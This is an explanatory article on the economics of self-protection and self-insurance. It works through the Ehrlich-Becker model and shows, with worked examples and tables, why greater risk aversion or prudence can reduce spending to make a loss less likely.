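# Risk aversion, prudence and spending to make a catastrophe less likely

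## Lowering the chance of a loss and lowering its size

In the economics of risk, self-protection is costly action that lowers the probability of a loss without changing its size, while self-insurance lowers the size of the loss without changing its probability. A burglar alarm is self-protection because it makes a burglary less likely but doesn't reduce what a burglar takes if one comes anyway. A safe is self-insurance because it limits what burglars can take but doesn't keep them out. *Self-Insurance and Self-Protection as Public Goods* (Lohse, Robledo and Schmidt, 2010) gives both examples and applies the same distinction to whole communities. A town can pay for police patrols, which make crime rarer, or for emergency medical aid, which makes the harm less severe once it has happened.

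The terms self-protection (lowering the chance of a loss) and self-insurance (lowering its size) go back to Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*. Many later papers use "prevention" to mean self-protection alone, while Courbage, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Prevention and Precaution*, use it for both. Real measures can be hard to classify. Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in *The Problem of the Uninsured*, count diet and exercise as self-protection against illness and early detection as self-insurance, but they concede that some health measures do both.

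More risk-averse people spend more on self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss. They may spend more or less on self-protection, which reduces the chance of a loss, although most people would first guess that they spend more. This bears on vaccination, safety features in cars, flood defences and, more recently, spending to avert a catastrophe from artificial intelligence. Explaining the result requires a definition of "cautious", and economists use two.

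### Risk aversion and prudence

The standard theory of choice under risk assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the person, and ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of these numbers weighted by probability. Bakija, in *Why Is Insurance Good*, compares $50,000 for sure with an even chance of $10,000 or $90,000, which also averages $50,000. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that utility is the square root of the dollar amount. The gamble's outcomes then have utilities of 100 and 300, so its expected utility is 200. The sure $50,000 has a utility of about 224, so the person prefers it. This person would even accept a sure $40,000 in place of the gamble, because its utility is also 200.

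Risk aversion is preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Under expected utility, this means that the utility function u flattens as wealth rises, so its second derivative is negative. An extra dollar then adds less utility at higher wealth. Economists call this added utility marginal utility and write it u′.

One person is more risk-averse than another if her utility function is an increasing concave transformation of the other's, which makes it more concave. The logarithm, for example, is such a transformation of the square root. Someone with logarithmic utility would accept as little as $30,000 for certain in place of the same gamble, $10,000 less than the person with square-root utility would.

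Prudence concerns where in the distribution the risk sits. Consider two gambles:

- a 20% chance of $10,000 and an 80% chance of $60,000
- an 80% chance of $40,000 and a 20% chance of $90,000

Two gambles each average $50,000 and have the same variance, the usual measure of spread. The first has a small chance of a very bad result, $10,000, and the second has a small chance of a very good one, $90,000. A prudent person prefers the second. With square-root utility, it is worth a sure $48,400, while the first is worth about $46,600. Risk aversion alone does not imply this preference, since risk-averse people with quadratic utility are indifferent between the two.

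Formally, prudence is a positive third derivative of the utility function u. Marginal utility rises as wealth falls for anyone who is risk-averse, and for a prudent person it rises faster the further wealth falls, so the worst outcomes weigh very heavily. In *The economics of self-protection*, Peter (2024) traces the term to Miles Kimball, who showed in 1990 that this property makes people save against an uncertain future. Carmen Menezes and colleagues had named the property downside risk aversion in 1980, and under expected utility the two terms describe the same people. Square-root and logarithmic utility functions imply both risk aversion and prudence, which is one reason everyday talk of "caution" doesn't distinguish the two traits.

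### The model of 1972

Ehrlich and Becker's setting has two possible states of the world. A person with wealth w may lose an amount L or may lose nothing, and she decides beforehand how much to spend, e. If the money goes on self-protection, the probability of the loss, p(e), falls as e rises. She chooses e to maximise

p(e)·u(w − e − L) + (1 − p(e))·u(w − e).

If the money goes on self-insurance, the probability p stays fixed and the loss L(e) shrinks as e rises. She then maximises

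p·u(w − e − L(e)) + (1 − p)·u(w − e).

The cost e appears in both states in both problems, because a person pays for the alarm or the safe whether or not a burglar comes.

At the best level of spending, one more dollar brings exactly as much utility as it costs. For self-protection that condition is

−p′(e)·[u(w − e) − u(w − e − L)] = p(e)·u′(w − e − L) + (1 − p(e))·u′(w − e).

The term −p′(e) is the drop in the probability of loss from spending one more dollar. The left side multiplies this drop by the difference in utility between escaping the loss and suffering it, which gives the gain from spending the dollar. The right side is the utility she gives up by spending it. Because she has one dollar less whether or not the loss occurs, this is the average of marginal utility over the two states. In a passage reproduced on the blog Healthcare Economist, Ehrlich and Becker describe the two sides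 as the marginal gain from a lower p and the marginal cost of having less income in both states.

For self-insurance the condition becomes

−L′(e)·p·u′(w − e − L(e)) = p·u′(w − e − L(e)) + (1 − p)·u′(w − e).

Here −L′(e) is the number of dollars by which one more dollar of spending shrinks the loss. She saves those dollars only if the loss happens, so p multiplies them. That is also when she is poorest, so each dollar is valued at her marginal utility in the bad state. The right side is the same average marginal utility as before.

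So the cost of a dollar takes the same form in both problems, and only the gains differ. Ehrlich and Yin conclude from this that if a risk-averse person uses both methods, her last dollar on self-protection must cut the probability of loss by a larger percentage than her last dollar on self-insurance cuts its size. Self-insurance narrows the spread of her possible incomes, which she also values, so she will keep buying it even where it reduces her expected loss (the probability times the size) by less than self-protection does.

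Economists usually assume that each further dollar of self-protection lowers the probability of a loss by less than the one before. Peter points out that even with these diminishing returns and a risk-averse person, expected utility need not have a single peak as spending rises, so the condition for self-protection could hold at a level of spending that is not the best one. Most papers either assume a single peak or restrict the function p(e) to guarantee one.

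### Why self-protection moves no income

Suppose the homeowner has $100,000, of which a burglar would take $40,000, and the chance of a burglary is 20%. She can spend $2,000 on either an alarm that cuts the chance to 15% or a safe that cuts the loss to $30,000. Either one lowers her expected loss by exactly $2,000.

| Choice | Chance of burglary | Wealth without a burglary | Wealth after a burglary | Average wealth |
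|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | $100,000 | $60,000 | $92,000 |
| Alarm | 15% | $98,000 | $58,000 | $92,000 |
| Safe | 20% | $98,000 | $68,000 | $92,000 |

The safe costs her $2,000 in the good state and leaves her $8,000 better off in the bad one. It moves money from the state where she is richer to the state where she is poorer, and every risk-averse person would accept it on these terms. Insurance works the same way. Bakija describes it as sending income from the state of the world where a person has plenty to the state where they have little.

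The alarm makes no such transfer. She pays $2,000 for it in both states, so the difference between them stays at $40,000. In Ehrlich and Becker's words, as Peter quotes them, "Unlike insurance, self-protection does not redistribute income". The alarm improves her chance of ending up in the good state, but it lowers her worst outcome from $60,000 to $58,000. As Lohse and colleagues note, the loss is also larger relative to the wealth she has left to bear it.

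Ehrlich and Becker conjectured that people who enjoy risk might want self-protection as much as people who avoid it. If self-protection does not make income more equal between states, the wish for equal income cannot be the main reason to buy it.

### What market insurance does to each

Ehrlich and Becker also considered a homeowner who can buy an ordinary policy, which charges a premium in advance and pays out after a burglary. They found that market insurance is a substitute for self-insurance, so people who can buy a policy spend less on safes. Both products move income into the bad state, in which a burglary happens. A homeowner with a policy is less poor in that state, so the extra money a safe would save her there is worth less to her.

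Suppose the homeowner in the table can buy insurance at a fair premium, equal to the average payout. If she is risk-averse, she insures the whole loss. Full cover on $40,000 at a 20% chance costs $8,000 and leaves her with $92,000 whether or not a burglar comes. If she buys the safe, she pays $2,000 for it and $6,000 to insure the remaining $30,000, and again ends with $92,000. She is therefore indifferent to buying the safe, which every risk-averse homeowner wanted when there was no insurance. Lohse and colleagues prove more generally that people with fair insurance choose self-insurance as if they did not mind risk, spending until the last dollar saves one dollar of expected loss. This is always less than they would have spent without the policy.

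Insurance has two opposing effects on self-protection, which is spending to make a loss less likely. It narrows the gap between the good state and the bad one, so people gain less from avoiding the bad one. But if the insurer charges less to people who are less likely to claim, self-protection such as installing an alarm also lowers the premium. Ehrlich and Becker concluded that insurance can therefore complement self-protection, so insured people may spend more on it.

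Whether an insured homeowner gains from buying an alarm depends on how her premium responds. If the insurer observes the alarm and prices the policy for a 15% chance of loss, her premium falls from $8,000 to $6,000, which covers the cost of the alarm. If the insurer cannot observe it, she pays $2,000 for the alarm and the same $8,000 premium as before, leaving her with $90,000 whether or not the loss occurs. She would be $2,000 better off without the alarm. Economists call this weakening of care moral hazard. Ehrlich and Yin think premiums are rather unlikely to respond to care in ordinary health insurance, where insurers set one price for a whole community and do not check who exercises.

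Lohse and colleagues find that even when a fair premium tracks the probability of loss perfectly, insurance lowers spending on self-protection if the loss is rare enough. Suppose the homeowner again has square-root utility. If she is fully insured at such a premium, each percentage point off the chance of burglary saves her $400, which is 1% of $40,000. Without insurance, and with a 20% chance of burglary, the same percentage point is worth about $426 to her, because she also avoids some of the hardship of being robbed. The policy therefore weakens her reason to buy an alarm. If the chance of burglary is 70%, the percentage point is worth only about $375 to her without insurance, less than the $400 it is worth with it. She will probably be paying for the alarm out of the $60,000 that a burglar leaves her, when each dollar matters more, and a policy that evens out her income makes the alarm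 easier to afford. Insurance and self-protection can therefore be complements for common losses, but not for rare ones, which include most disasters.

Access to alarms and safes can also reduce demand for insurance. Insurers charge more than the fair rate to cover their costs, which gives people a reason to rely on these measures alone. Ehrlich and Yin argue that going without a policy can be rational even for risk-averse people who have such alternatives. They mention that only 17% of California's homeowners held earthquake insurance when they wrote.

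Fair premiums also require an insurer who can pay the claims. Lohse and colleagues justify fair premiums by assuming that losses strike people independently, as burglaries roughly do, so the premiums of the many households that avoid a loss cover the claims of the few that do not. They contrast this with a dam on an island, whose failure would hit nearly everyone there. An insurer who covered only the islanders would owe nearly all of them money at once. Unless someone off the island shares the risk, the islanders can only strengthen the dam, limit the damage if it breaks, and bear the remaining loss themselves.

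## Why a more risk-averse person may spend less on lowering the chance of loss

Ehrlich and Becker only conjectured that the demand for self-protection might have little to do with risk aversion. Thirteen years later, Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1985), in *Self-insurance, self-protection and increased risk aversion*, proved that higher risk aversion raises spending on self-insurance but may raise or lower spending on self-protection. The proof needs little more than the conditions for the best level of spending that Ehrlich and Becker had derived. By Peter's account, the paper is now the second-most cited on the subject.

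### Two people facing the same loss

Ann and Bea have the same wealth w, face the same loss L and can buy the same protection. Ann's utility function is u. Bea is more risk-averse, so her utility function is v = k(u), where k is increasing and concave. Ann's best level of spending is e*, which leaves her with a loss probability of p* = p(e*). Starting from e*, would Bea want to spend a dollar more or a dollar less?

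Write G = w − e* for wealth if no loss occurs (the good state) and B = w − e* − L for wealth if it does (the bad state). Since e* is best for Ann, her gain from one more dollar equals her cost:

−p′(e*)·[u(G) − u(B)] = p*·u′(B) + (1 − p*)·u′(G).

Bea's gain minus her cost is

−p′(e*)·[v(G) − v(B)] − [p*·v′(B) + (1 − p*)·v′(G)].

Utility has no natural zero or unit, much like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so stretching and shifting Bea's utility numbers changes none of her choices. Choose the scale on which v(G) = u(G) and v(B) = u(B). Escaping the loss is then worth the same number of units to both women, and so is a given cut in its probability. Ann's condition gives the size of that gain, p*·u′(B) + (1 − p*)·u′(G). Substitute it into Bea's expression, replace v′ with k′(u)·u′, and her net gain from spending another dollar becomes

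p*·u′(B)·[1 − k′(u(B))] + (1 − p*)·u′(G)·[1 − k′(u(G))].

On the chosen scale, k leaves u(B) and u(G) unchanged, so its average slope between them is 1. Because k is concave, its slope is steeper than average at the lower end, where k′(u(B)) is above 1, and flatter at the upper end, where k′(u(G)) is below 1. The term with p* is therefore negative and the term with 1 − p* is positive.

In other words, giving up another dollar hurts Bea more than Ann if the loss happens and less than Ann if it doesn't. When the loss is unlikely, the good state dominates the sum and Bea wants to spend more than Ann. When the loss is likely, the bad state dominates and she wants to spend less. (This assumes, as most papers do, that Bea's expected utility has a single peak.)

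### Why the same argument favours safes

For self-insurance, p is fixed and wealth in the bad state is B = w − e* − L(e*). After collecting the terms for each state, Ann's condition reads

p·[−L′(e*) − 1]·u′(B) = (1 − p)·u′(G).

If the loss happens, Ann's last dollar on the safe saves −L′(e*) dollars, which is more than the dollar it cost. If the loss doesn't happen, the dollar is gone. Bea weighs the same two amounts, but her utility function multiplies the gain if the loss happens by k′(u(B)) and the dollar lost if it doesn't by k′(u(G)). Because k is concave, the first multiplier is larger. Bea therefore gains from spending more than Ann, whatever the value of p.

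Briys, Schlesinger and Graf v.d. Schulenburg (1991), in *Reliability of Risk Management*, illustrate this with exponential utility, u(x) = −exp(−a·x). The constant a is absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, the proportional rate at which marginal utility falls as wealth rises. In their example, there is a 20% chance of losing 2 units, and spending e shrinks that loss to 2·exp(−e). A risk-neutral person, who cares only about average wealth, would spend nothing. Solving the example gives spending of about 8%, 22% and 33% of the potential loss when a times that loss is 2, 4 and 10. Spending keeps rising with risk aversion but never exceeds 35%, because beyond that level another unit of spending would reduce the loss by less than one unit.

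### Paying and suffering the loss anyway

The negative term in Bea's sum comes from the one case where she pays for protection and the loss happens anyway. After a burglary, the homeowner with the $2,000 alarm has $58,000 instead of $60,000. Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *Risk and Choice*, attribute the result to this lower wealth in the worst state. Crainich, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt, in *The Value of Risk Reduction*, give the same reason why willingness to pay for a lower probability does not consistently rise or fall with risk aversion.

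The extreme case is someone who judges every plan by its worst possible outcome. She buys self-insurance until another dollar would reduce the loss by only a dollar, because each purchase up to that point improves her worst outcome. She spends nothing on an alarm that cuts the chance of burglary from 20% to 15%, or even to 1%, because her worst outcome is still a burglary, and buying the alarm would leave her with less money if one happened. She would pay for an alarm only if it cut the chance to zero, and then she would pay anything up to the full loss, because a burglary would no longer be possible.

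A change in who bears the cost shows how much depends on paying in the bad state. Peter describes a model by Liqun Liu and colleagues in which a person hires a lawyer who charges only if the case ends well. She then maximises

p(e)·u(w − L) + (1 − p(e))·u(w − e).

Neither Ann nor Bea now pays the fee e in the bad state, so the negative term disappears from the earlier derivation. Only the positive term remains, so Bea always agrees to a higher fee than Ann. People can rarely buy burglar alarms or flood barriers for a fee they owe only if no loss happens.

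Gollier and colleagues compare self-protection to buying raffle tickets. Each ticket raises the chance of the good outcome but costs the same whether or not it wins, so it leaves the loser slightly poorer. We would not expect the most cautious people to buy the most tickets. The comparison fits best when the good outcome is unlikely. It fits less well when someone already has a 95% chance of escaping a loss, and in that case Bea's extra dislike of the bad state usually does make her spend more.

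### How much people would pay to halve a risk

Exponential utility makes it easy to see how willingness to pay changes as risk aversion rises. Let t be the largest amount a person would pay to cut the probability of losing L from p₀ to p₁. At that price she is indifferent between paying and not paying, which gives

t = (1/a)·ln[(1 − p₀ + p₀·exp(aL)) / (1 − p₁ + p₁·exp(aL))].

Her wealth cancels out of the formula, so the answer depends only on the loss, the two probabilities and a. The table uses L = 100 and compares halving a 10% risk with removing it. To illustrate the different degrees of risk aversion, it also shows what each person would pay to avoid a 50% chance of losing 100.

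| a × L | To escape a 50% chance of losing 100 | To cut a 10% chance to 5% | To cut a 10% chance to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 62 | 7.6 | 16 |
| 4 | 83 | 13.7 | 46 |
| 10 | 93 | 6.9 | 77 |
| 20 | 97 | 3.5 | 88 |

As a × L increases, willingness to pay for halving the risk rises from 5 to a peak of just under 14, when a × L is about 3.7, and then falls. When a × L is 20, it is less than a risk-neutral person would pay. Willingness to pay for removing the risk keeps rising and approaches the whole loss of 100.

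If some risk remains and a × L is large, the terms containing exp(aL) dominate both the top and bottom of the fraction in the formula. The fraction then approaches p₀/p₁, which is 2 here, and t approaches ln(2)/a, or about 69 divided by a × L. This amount shrinks towards zero as a rises. The person values halving the probability of disaster, but she values the money she would have in the disaster so highly that she will give up very little of it. If p₁ is zero, the bottom of the fraction is 1, so nothing offsets the growth of exp(aL) on top and t approaches L.

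The fall begins only at a high degree of risk aversion. Economists often measure risk aversion relative to wealth by multiplying a by the person's wealth. The result is the curvature γ, which is constant for each power utility function, such as ½ for the square root and 1 for the logarithm. So a × L is roughly γ times the share of wealth at stake. For someone with γ = 2 who could lose half her wealth, a × L is about 1, and more risk aversion still raises what she would pay to halve a 10% risk. With the same potential loss, she would need a γ of about 20 for a × L to reach 10. The intuition that cautious people pay more for safety therefore holds for ordinary losses that are fairly rare, but it fails for people with extreme risk aversion, for losses that take nearly everything, and for losses that are likely to happen.

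### A spread at the bottom and a contraction at the top

Eric Briys and Harris Schlesinger gave a more general explanation in 1990. They started from Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz's definition of risk, in which one of two gambles with the same average is riskier if every risk-averse person prefers the other. A change to the riskier gamble is a mean-preserving spread, and a change to the less risky one is a mean-preserving contraction. Insurance at a fair price is a contraction, and so is the homeowner's $2,000 safe.

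Self-protection at a fair price is neither. As Peter describes the finding, it spreads out the low levels of wealth and draws the high levels together. Splitting the purchase of the homeowner's alarm into two steps, with an imaginary stage halfway, shows this exactly.

| Stage | Possible levels of wealth | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 20% chance of $60,000, 80% chance of $100,000 | $92,000 |
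| Halfway | 15% chance of $58,000, 5% chance of $66,000, 80% chance of $100,000 | $92,000 |
| Alarm | 15% chance of $58,000, 85% chance of $98,000 | $92,000 |

Going from no alarm to the halfway stage splits the $60,000 outcome into a worse one and a better one with the same average, which every risk-averse person dislikes. Going from halfway to the alarm merges the $66,000 and $100,000 outcomes into one of $98,000, again with the same average, which every risk-averse person likes. Whether she buys the alarm depends on which change matters more to her, and we can't tell which does just from knowing that she is risk-averse.

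With square-root or logarithmic utility, the homeowner buys the alarm. With power utility, she refuses it once γ exceeds about 9, although she would still buy the safe for the same $2,000. A very risk-averse homeowner gives the most weight to the worst outcomes, and the alarm makes those worse because she bears both the loss and the $2,000 expense.

### The probability threshold

The sign of Bea's net gain depends on p*, so there must be a value of p* at which it changes. Setting her net gain to zero gives this probability threshold:

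[u′(G) − v′(G)] / {[u′(G) − v′(G)] + [v′(B) − u′(B)]}.

Spending a dollar hurts Bea less than Ann if no loss occurs, by u′(G) − v′(G), and more if the loss occurs, by v′(B) − u′(B). Bea spends more than Ann if Ann's remaining risk p* is below the threshold, and less if it is above.

Peter credits this solution to Jullien, Salanié and Salanié (1999). In *Should More Risk-Averse Agents Exert More Effort?*, they ask whether we should expect more risk-averse drivers to drive more cautiously. They also consider cases with many possible sizes of loss, and give sufficient conditions for the answer to be yes.

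If both women have quadratic utility, the threshold is one half, as Dionne and Eeckhoudt found in their original example. Each woman's marginal utility is then a straight line. The two lines have the same area under them between B and G, because escaping the loss is worth the same number of units to both women. The lines must therefore cross midway between B and G, so the gap between them is the same size at B as at G.

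The same number follows from the variance. A person with quadratic utility cares only about the average and variance of her wealth. With two possible outcomes, the variance is p(1 − p)L², which is greatest when p is one half. Cutting a 20% risk therefore reduces the variance, while cutting an 80% risk leaves it higher than before unless the probability falls to 20% or less. Gollier and colleagues explain that one half recurs in this literature because, for small losses, the variance is nearly all that matters whatever the utility function.

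For larger losses the threshold can be far lower. If Ann is risk-neutral and Bea has exponential utility, it simplifies to

1/(aL) − 1/(exp(aL) − 1).

This threshold is about 42% when a × L is 1, 23% when it is 4, 10% when it is 10 and 5% when it is 20. It is below one half because exponential utility implies prudence. The threshold is also below one half for a comparison of two moderately risk-averse people. If the $2,000 alarm is the best choice for a homeowner with square-root utility, the threshold for comparing her with a homeowner with logarithmic utility is about 39%.

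Dachraoui, Dionne and colleagues (2004), in *Comparative Mixed Risk Aversion*, consider utility functions whose derivatives alternate in sign, which include most of those in common use. They also adopt a stricter definition of "more risk-averse". Under that definition, more risk-averse people spend less on reducing the probability of a loss when it is above one half. They spend more only when the probability is below one half, and even then not always.

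Peter explains that a threshold is difficult to apply to real people. The probability p* is the risk that remains after Ann has chosen her spending, so it depends on her preferences as well as on the danger. The threshold depends on both women's utility functions. If Bea bought less protection than Ann, an economist could not tell whether this contradicted the theory without first measuring how each of them valued money at two different levels of wealth. In an earlier paper, *When is safety a normal good?*, Peter (2022) concedes that an economist might call such results a complicated way of saying "it depends".

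### No two people can be ranked for every kind of protection

Risk aversion does not order people by their spending on self-protection, and Sweeney and Beard (1992), in *Self-Protection in the Expected-Utility-of-Wealth Model*, proved that under expected utility no other trait does either. Economists call the relationship between spending and the probability of loss, p(e), the technology. Sweeney and Beard called one person "more cautious" than another if, with the same wealth and the same possible loss, she would spend more on self-protection under every technology in a broad class. They showed that for any two people there is a technology under which the first spends more and another under which the second does, so neither is more cautious.

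The threshold may explain why Bea, who is more risk-averse than Ann, sometimes spends less than Ann does. Bea spends more than Ann if the technology leaves Ann with a probability of loss below the threshold, and less if it leaves Ann with one above it. The same reversal appears in what the homeowner with $100,000, of which she might lose $40,000, would pay to cut the probability of loss by five percentage points.

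| Utility function | To cut the chance from 10% to 5% | To cut the chance from 70% to 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Square root | $2,210 | $1,880 |
| Logarithm | $2,440 | $1,760 |

The ranking of all three homeowners reverses between the two columns, though none of them has extreme preferences. Both risk-averse homeowners would pay more than the risk-neutral one to make the rare loss less likely, and less to make the common loss less likely.

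The theorem is stronger than Dionne and Eeckhoudt's result because it rules out every definition of "cautious" that doesn't depend on what the person is buying. Claims such as "a cautious society would spend more on prevention" therefore need a statement of how likely the loss is and how much spending lowers that likelihood. The theorem still allows rankings of caution that hold over a narrower range of technologies. For example, if the only protection considered is against rare losses, more risk-averse people may well always buy more of it.

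Eeckhoudt, Liu and Meyer, in *Restricted increases in risk aversion and their application*, propose stricter definitions of "more risk-averse" that yield definite predictions for self-protection where the usual definition does not. Fagart and Fluet (2014), in *Risk Aversion and Incentives*, keep the general definition and work out when greater risk aversion leads to more spending, less spending or no change. Both approaches get clear results by adding assumptions about preferences or technology. Bleichrodt (2022), in *The prevention puzzle*, notes that fifty years of work on Ehrlich and Becker's simple model have produced few clear predictions that could guide policy.

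### Whether richer people buy more safety

Greater wealth can likewise raise or lower spending on protection. Most common utility functions imply that absolute risk aversion falls as people grow richer, so a wealthier person behaves like a less risk-averse one. She can spare a dollar more easily, which encourages spending on protection, but the loss would also hurt her less, so she gains less from avoiding it.

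In a second 1992 paper, Sweeney and Beard showed that the effect of wealth on self-protection also depends on a probability threshold. If absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, richer people spend more on self-protection when the loss probability is above the threshold and less when it is below. With exponential utility, absolute risk aversion is constant and wealth has no effect.

The homeowner with logarithmic utility would pay about $2,440 to cut the chance of losing $40,000 from 10% to 5%. If she had $200,000 instead of $100,000, she would pay about $2,190. For a cut from 70% to 65%, she would pay more when richer, about $1,910 instead of $1,760. In both cases, extra wealth brings her payment closer to the $2,000 that a risk-neutral person would pay.

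Sweeney and Beard thought the threshold could lie almost anywhere between zero and one. In a 2022 paper, Peter shows that it is below one half for a class of utility functions that includes the logarithmic and power forms, and he calculates it for several of them. Unless the loss would take a large share of a person's wealth and she is also highly risk-averse, the threshold is high enough that most losses fall below it, so richer people should buy less safety against them. Peter finds this hard to believe, since one would expect wealthy households to spend more to protect their property.

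Peter's explanation is that richer people usually have more to lose. He finds that spending on safety rises with income, whatever the probability of loss, if relative risk aversion is below 2, the loss would take less than half of a person's wealth, and each extra dollar of income adds at least 25 cents to the possible loss. If the homeowner's wealth and possible loss both double, to $200,000 and $80,000, the amount she would pay to cut the probability from 10% to 5% also doubles, to about $4,880.

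## Why prudence can reduce spending on self-protection

Paying to make a loss less likely spreads out the low levels of wealth and draws the high ones together, and we can't tell from risk aversion alone which change matters more to a person. We often can tell from prudence, meaning a positive third derivative of the utility function u, and it weighs against paying. Peter gives an example in which prudence is the only thing that affects the decision.

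A person has wealth of 200 and a 65% chance of losing 100. She can pay 30 to cut that chance to 35%.

| | Without the payment | With the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Possible wealth | 65% chance of 100, 35% chance of 200 | 35% chance of 70, 65% chance of 170 |
| Average | 135 | 135 |
| Variance | 2,275 | 2,275 |
| Skewness | +0.63 | −0.63 |

The payment equals the fall in the expected loss, from 65 to 35, so her average wealth stays the same. The variance, p(1 − p)L², is also the same at 65% as at 35%. Only the skewness changes. Without the payment, she will probably have 100 but may have 200. The payment makes the skewness negative, meaning that the long tail is on the side of bad outcomes, since she will then probably have 170 but may have only 70.

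Every prudent person turns this offer down. To see why, split the purchase into two steps, as with the burglar alarm.

| Stage | Possible levels of wealth |
|---|---|
| No payment | 65% chance of 100, 35% chance of 200 |
| Halfway | 35% chance of 70, 30% chance of 135, 35% chance of 200 |
| Payment | 35% chance of 70, 65% chance of 170 |

The first step spreads the outcome of 100 into 70 and 135, which raises the variance by 682.5. The second merges 135 and 200 into 170, which lowers the variance by the same amount. All the spreading happens at wealth below 135, and all the merging above it. A small spread lowers expected utility in proportion to −u″ at the wealth where it happens, and for a prudent person −u″ falls as wealth rises. The spread therefore lowers her expected utility by more than the merger raises it.

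A person with logarithmic utility values the gamble at a sure 127.5 without the payment and 124.6 with it. She would pay at most about 27.4 for the cut in probability, so she turns it down at 30. A person with quadratic utility is indifferent. A person with utility w − w³/200,000, who is risk-averse but imprudent at these levels of wealth, pays the 30.

The argument does not depend on the sign of u″, so in this example a prudent person declines whether they like or dislike risk. For instance, a person with utility exp(w/100), who likes risk but is prudent, also declines.

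### Comparing everyone with a risk-neutral person

Peter's example fixes the price and both probabilities. In *The impact of prudence on optimal prevention*, Eeckhoudt and Gollier (2005) let people choose how much to spend and compared their choices with a risk-neutral person's.

Let Ann now be risk-neutral. She spends until the last dollar lowers her expected loss by exactly one dollar, so −p′(e*)·L = 1, and she is left with a loss probability of p*. Bea faces the same loss and has utility function v. As before, G is wealth without the loss and B is wealth after it, both at Ann's level of spending. Since −p′(e*) is 1/L, Bea's net gain from spending one dollar more than Ann is

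[v(G) − v(B)]/L − [p*·v′(B) + (1 − p*)·v′(G)].

The first term is Bea's marginal utility averaged over every level of wealth between B and G. The second is her marginal utility averaged over just the two ends, with the probabilities as weights. Adding and subtracting the simple average of the two ends separates the roles of prudence and risk aversion:

{[v(G) − v(B)]/L − ½·[v′(B) + v′(G)]} + (½ − p*)·[v′(B) − v′(G)].

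If Bea is prudent, the graph of her marginal utility against wealth lies below the straight line joining its two ends. Her average marginal utility between the ends is therefore lower than the average of its values at the ends, so the part in curly brackets is negative. If she is risk-averse, v′(B) is larger than v′(G), so the last part is positive when p* is below one half and negative when p* is above one half.

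Eeckhoudt and Gollier's results follow from these signs:

- If p* is exactly one half, the last part vanishes. Everyone who is prudent spends less than Ann, everyone who is imprudent spends more, and people with quadratic utility spend the same.
- If p* is above one half, both parts are negative for anyone who is risk-averse and prudent, so she spends less than Ann.
- If p* is below one half, risk aversion raises spending and prudence lowers it. A risk-averse, imprudent person certainly spends more than Ann. A risk-averse, prudent person may spend more or less.

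The effect of risk aversion and prudence together has no definite direction when the probability of loss is below one half, and this case matters most because it covers nearly every loss that people worry about. Suppose that a risk-neutral homeowner's best choice is a $2,000 alarm, which leaves her with a 15% chance of burglary, $98,000 if no burglar comes and $58,000 if one does. For a homeowner with logarithmic utility in the same position, the risk-aversion part is about four times as large as the prudence part, so she wants to spend more than $2,000. In power utility, raising a single number, the curvature γ, increases both risk aversion and prudence. When γ is 5, the risk-aversion part is only about 1.5 times as large as the prudence part. When γ is 10, the two almost cancel, and when it is 15, the prudence part is larger and she wants to spend less than $2,000.

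### What economists mean by a prudent person

Eeckhoudt and Gollier conclude that prudence tends to reduce spending on self-protection. The everyday meaning of "prudent" suggests the opposite, since most people would use the word for a homeowner who buys an alarm.

Economists call a person prudent if she wants money available when things go badly, which is why she saves against an uncertain future. Money she spends on a burglar alarm is no longer available if a burglary happens anyway. Prudence in this sense does not mean foresight or attention to danger.

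Prudence is also hard to avoid assuming. Anyone whose absolute risk aversion falls as she gets richer is prudent, and most economists think this describes people well. If a risk-averse person were imprudent at every level of wealth, her marginal utility would fall faster and faster as she got richer until it reached zero, and beyond that point she would not want more money.

The conflict between prudence and self-protection depends on people paying out of the same wealth that the loss will hit. Menegatti (2009), in *Optimal prevention and prudence in a two-period model*, found that prudence raises spending when people pay in one period and face the loss in the next.

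### Why prudence hardly matters for small losses

Christophe Courbage and Béatrice Rey showed in 2008 that the answer becomes simple for small losses. A small gamble costs a risk-averse person about half her absolute risk aversion, a, times the variance. Her willingness to pay to cut the loss probability from p₀ to p₁ is therefore roughly

(p₀ − p₁)·L + ½·a·[p₀(1 − p₀) − p₁(1 − p₁)]·L².

The first term is the fall in the expected loss, and the second is what she would pay for the fall in the variance. If the probability of the loss is below one half, cutting it reduces the variance, so more risk-averse people would pay more. Prudence appears only in further terms that contain L³ or higher powers, which are negligible when L is small.

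But when the loss is small enough for this approximation, risk aversion hardly matters either. A homeowner with $100,000 and logarithmic utility who might lose $1,000 would pay about $50.20 to cut the chance of loss from 10% to 5%, which is only 20 cents more than a risk-neutral person would pay. Risk aversion affects spending noticeably only when the loss is large, and prudence has to be taken into account for losses of that size.

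### Trading downside risk for something better

In 2000, W. Henry Chiu studied how much people would pay to reduce the probability of a larger loss by a given amount. He found that a more risk-averse person would pay more if the initial probability is below a threshold. That threshold depends on how strongly she dislikes both added downside risk and risk in general.

Peter's example can illustrate this, with wealth still at 200 and the loss at 100. If people are offered a cut of 30 percentage points in the probability of the loss, a risk-neutral person would pay exactly 30, whatever the starting probability. The others would pay more than 30 only if the starting probability is below the figure in the table.

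| Utility function | Starting probability below which she pays more than 30 |
|---|---|
| Quadratic | 65% |
| Square root | 56% |
| Logarithm | 53% |
| Power, γ = 5 | 37% |

People with quadratic utility pay more whenever the cut reduces the variance. The other three are prudent, which lowers the threshold. The person with logarithmic utility would pay only 27.4 for a cut from 65% to 35%, but about 35.6 for a cut from 35% to 5%.

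A gamble with lower skewness does not always have more downside risk. In 2010, Chiu gave a condition under which people's preferences between gambles depend only on the mean, the variance and the third moment (the average cubed deviation from the mean, which economists use to calculate skewness). Gambles with only two outcomes always meet this condition, so it is safe to discuss downside risk in terms of skewness in the model with one possible loss.

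In practice, spending more on self-protection usually changes the average outcome, the variance or both. Michel Denuit, Louis Eeckhoudt, Liqun Liu and Jack Meyer showed in 2016 that the effect of any increase in self-protection can be split into an increase in downside risk and a remaining change. A person who dislikes downside risk will spend more only if the remaining change benefits her by more than the added downside risk harms her.

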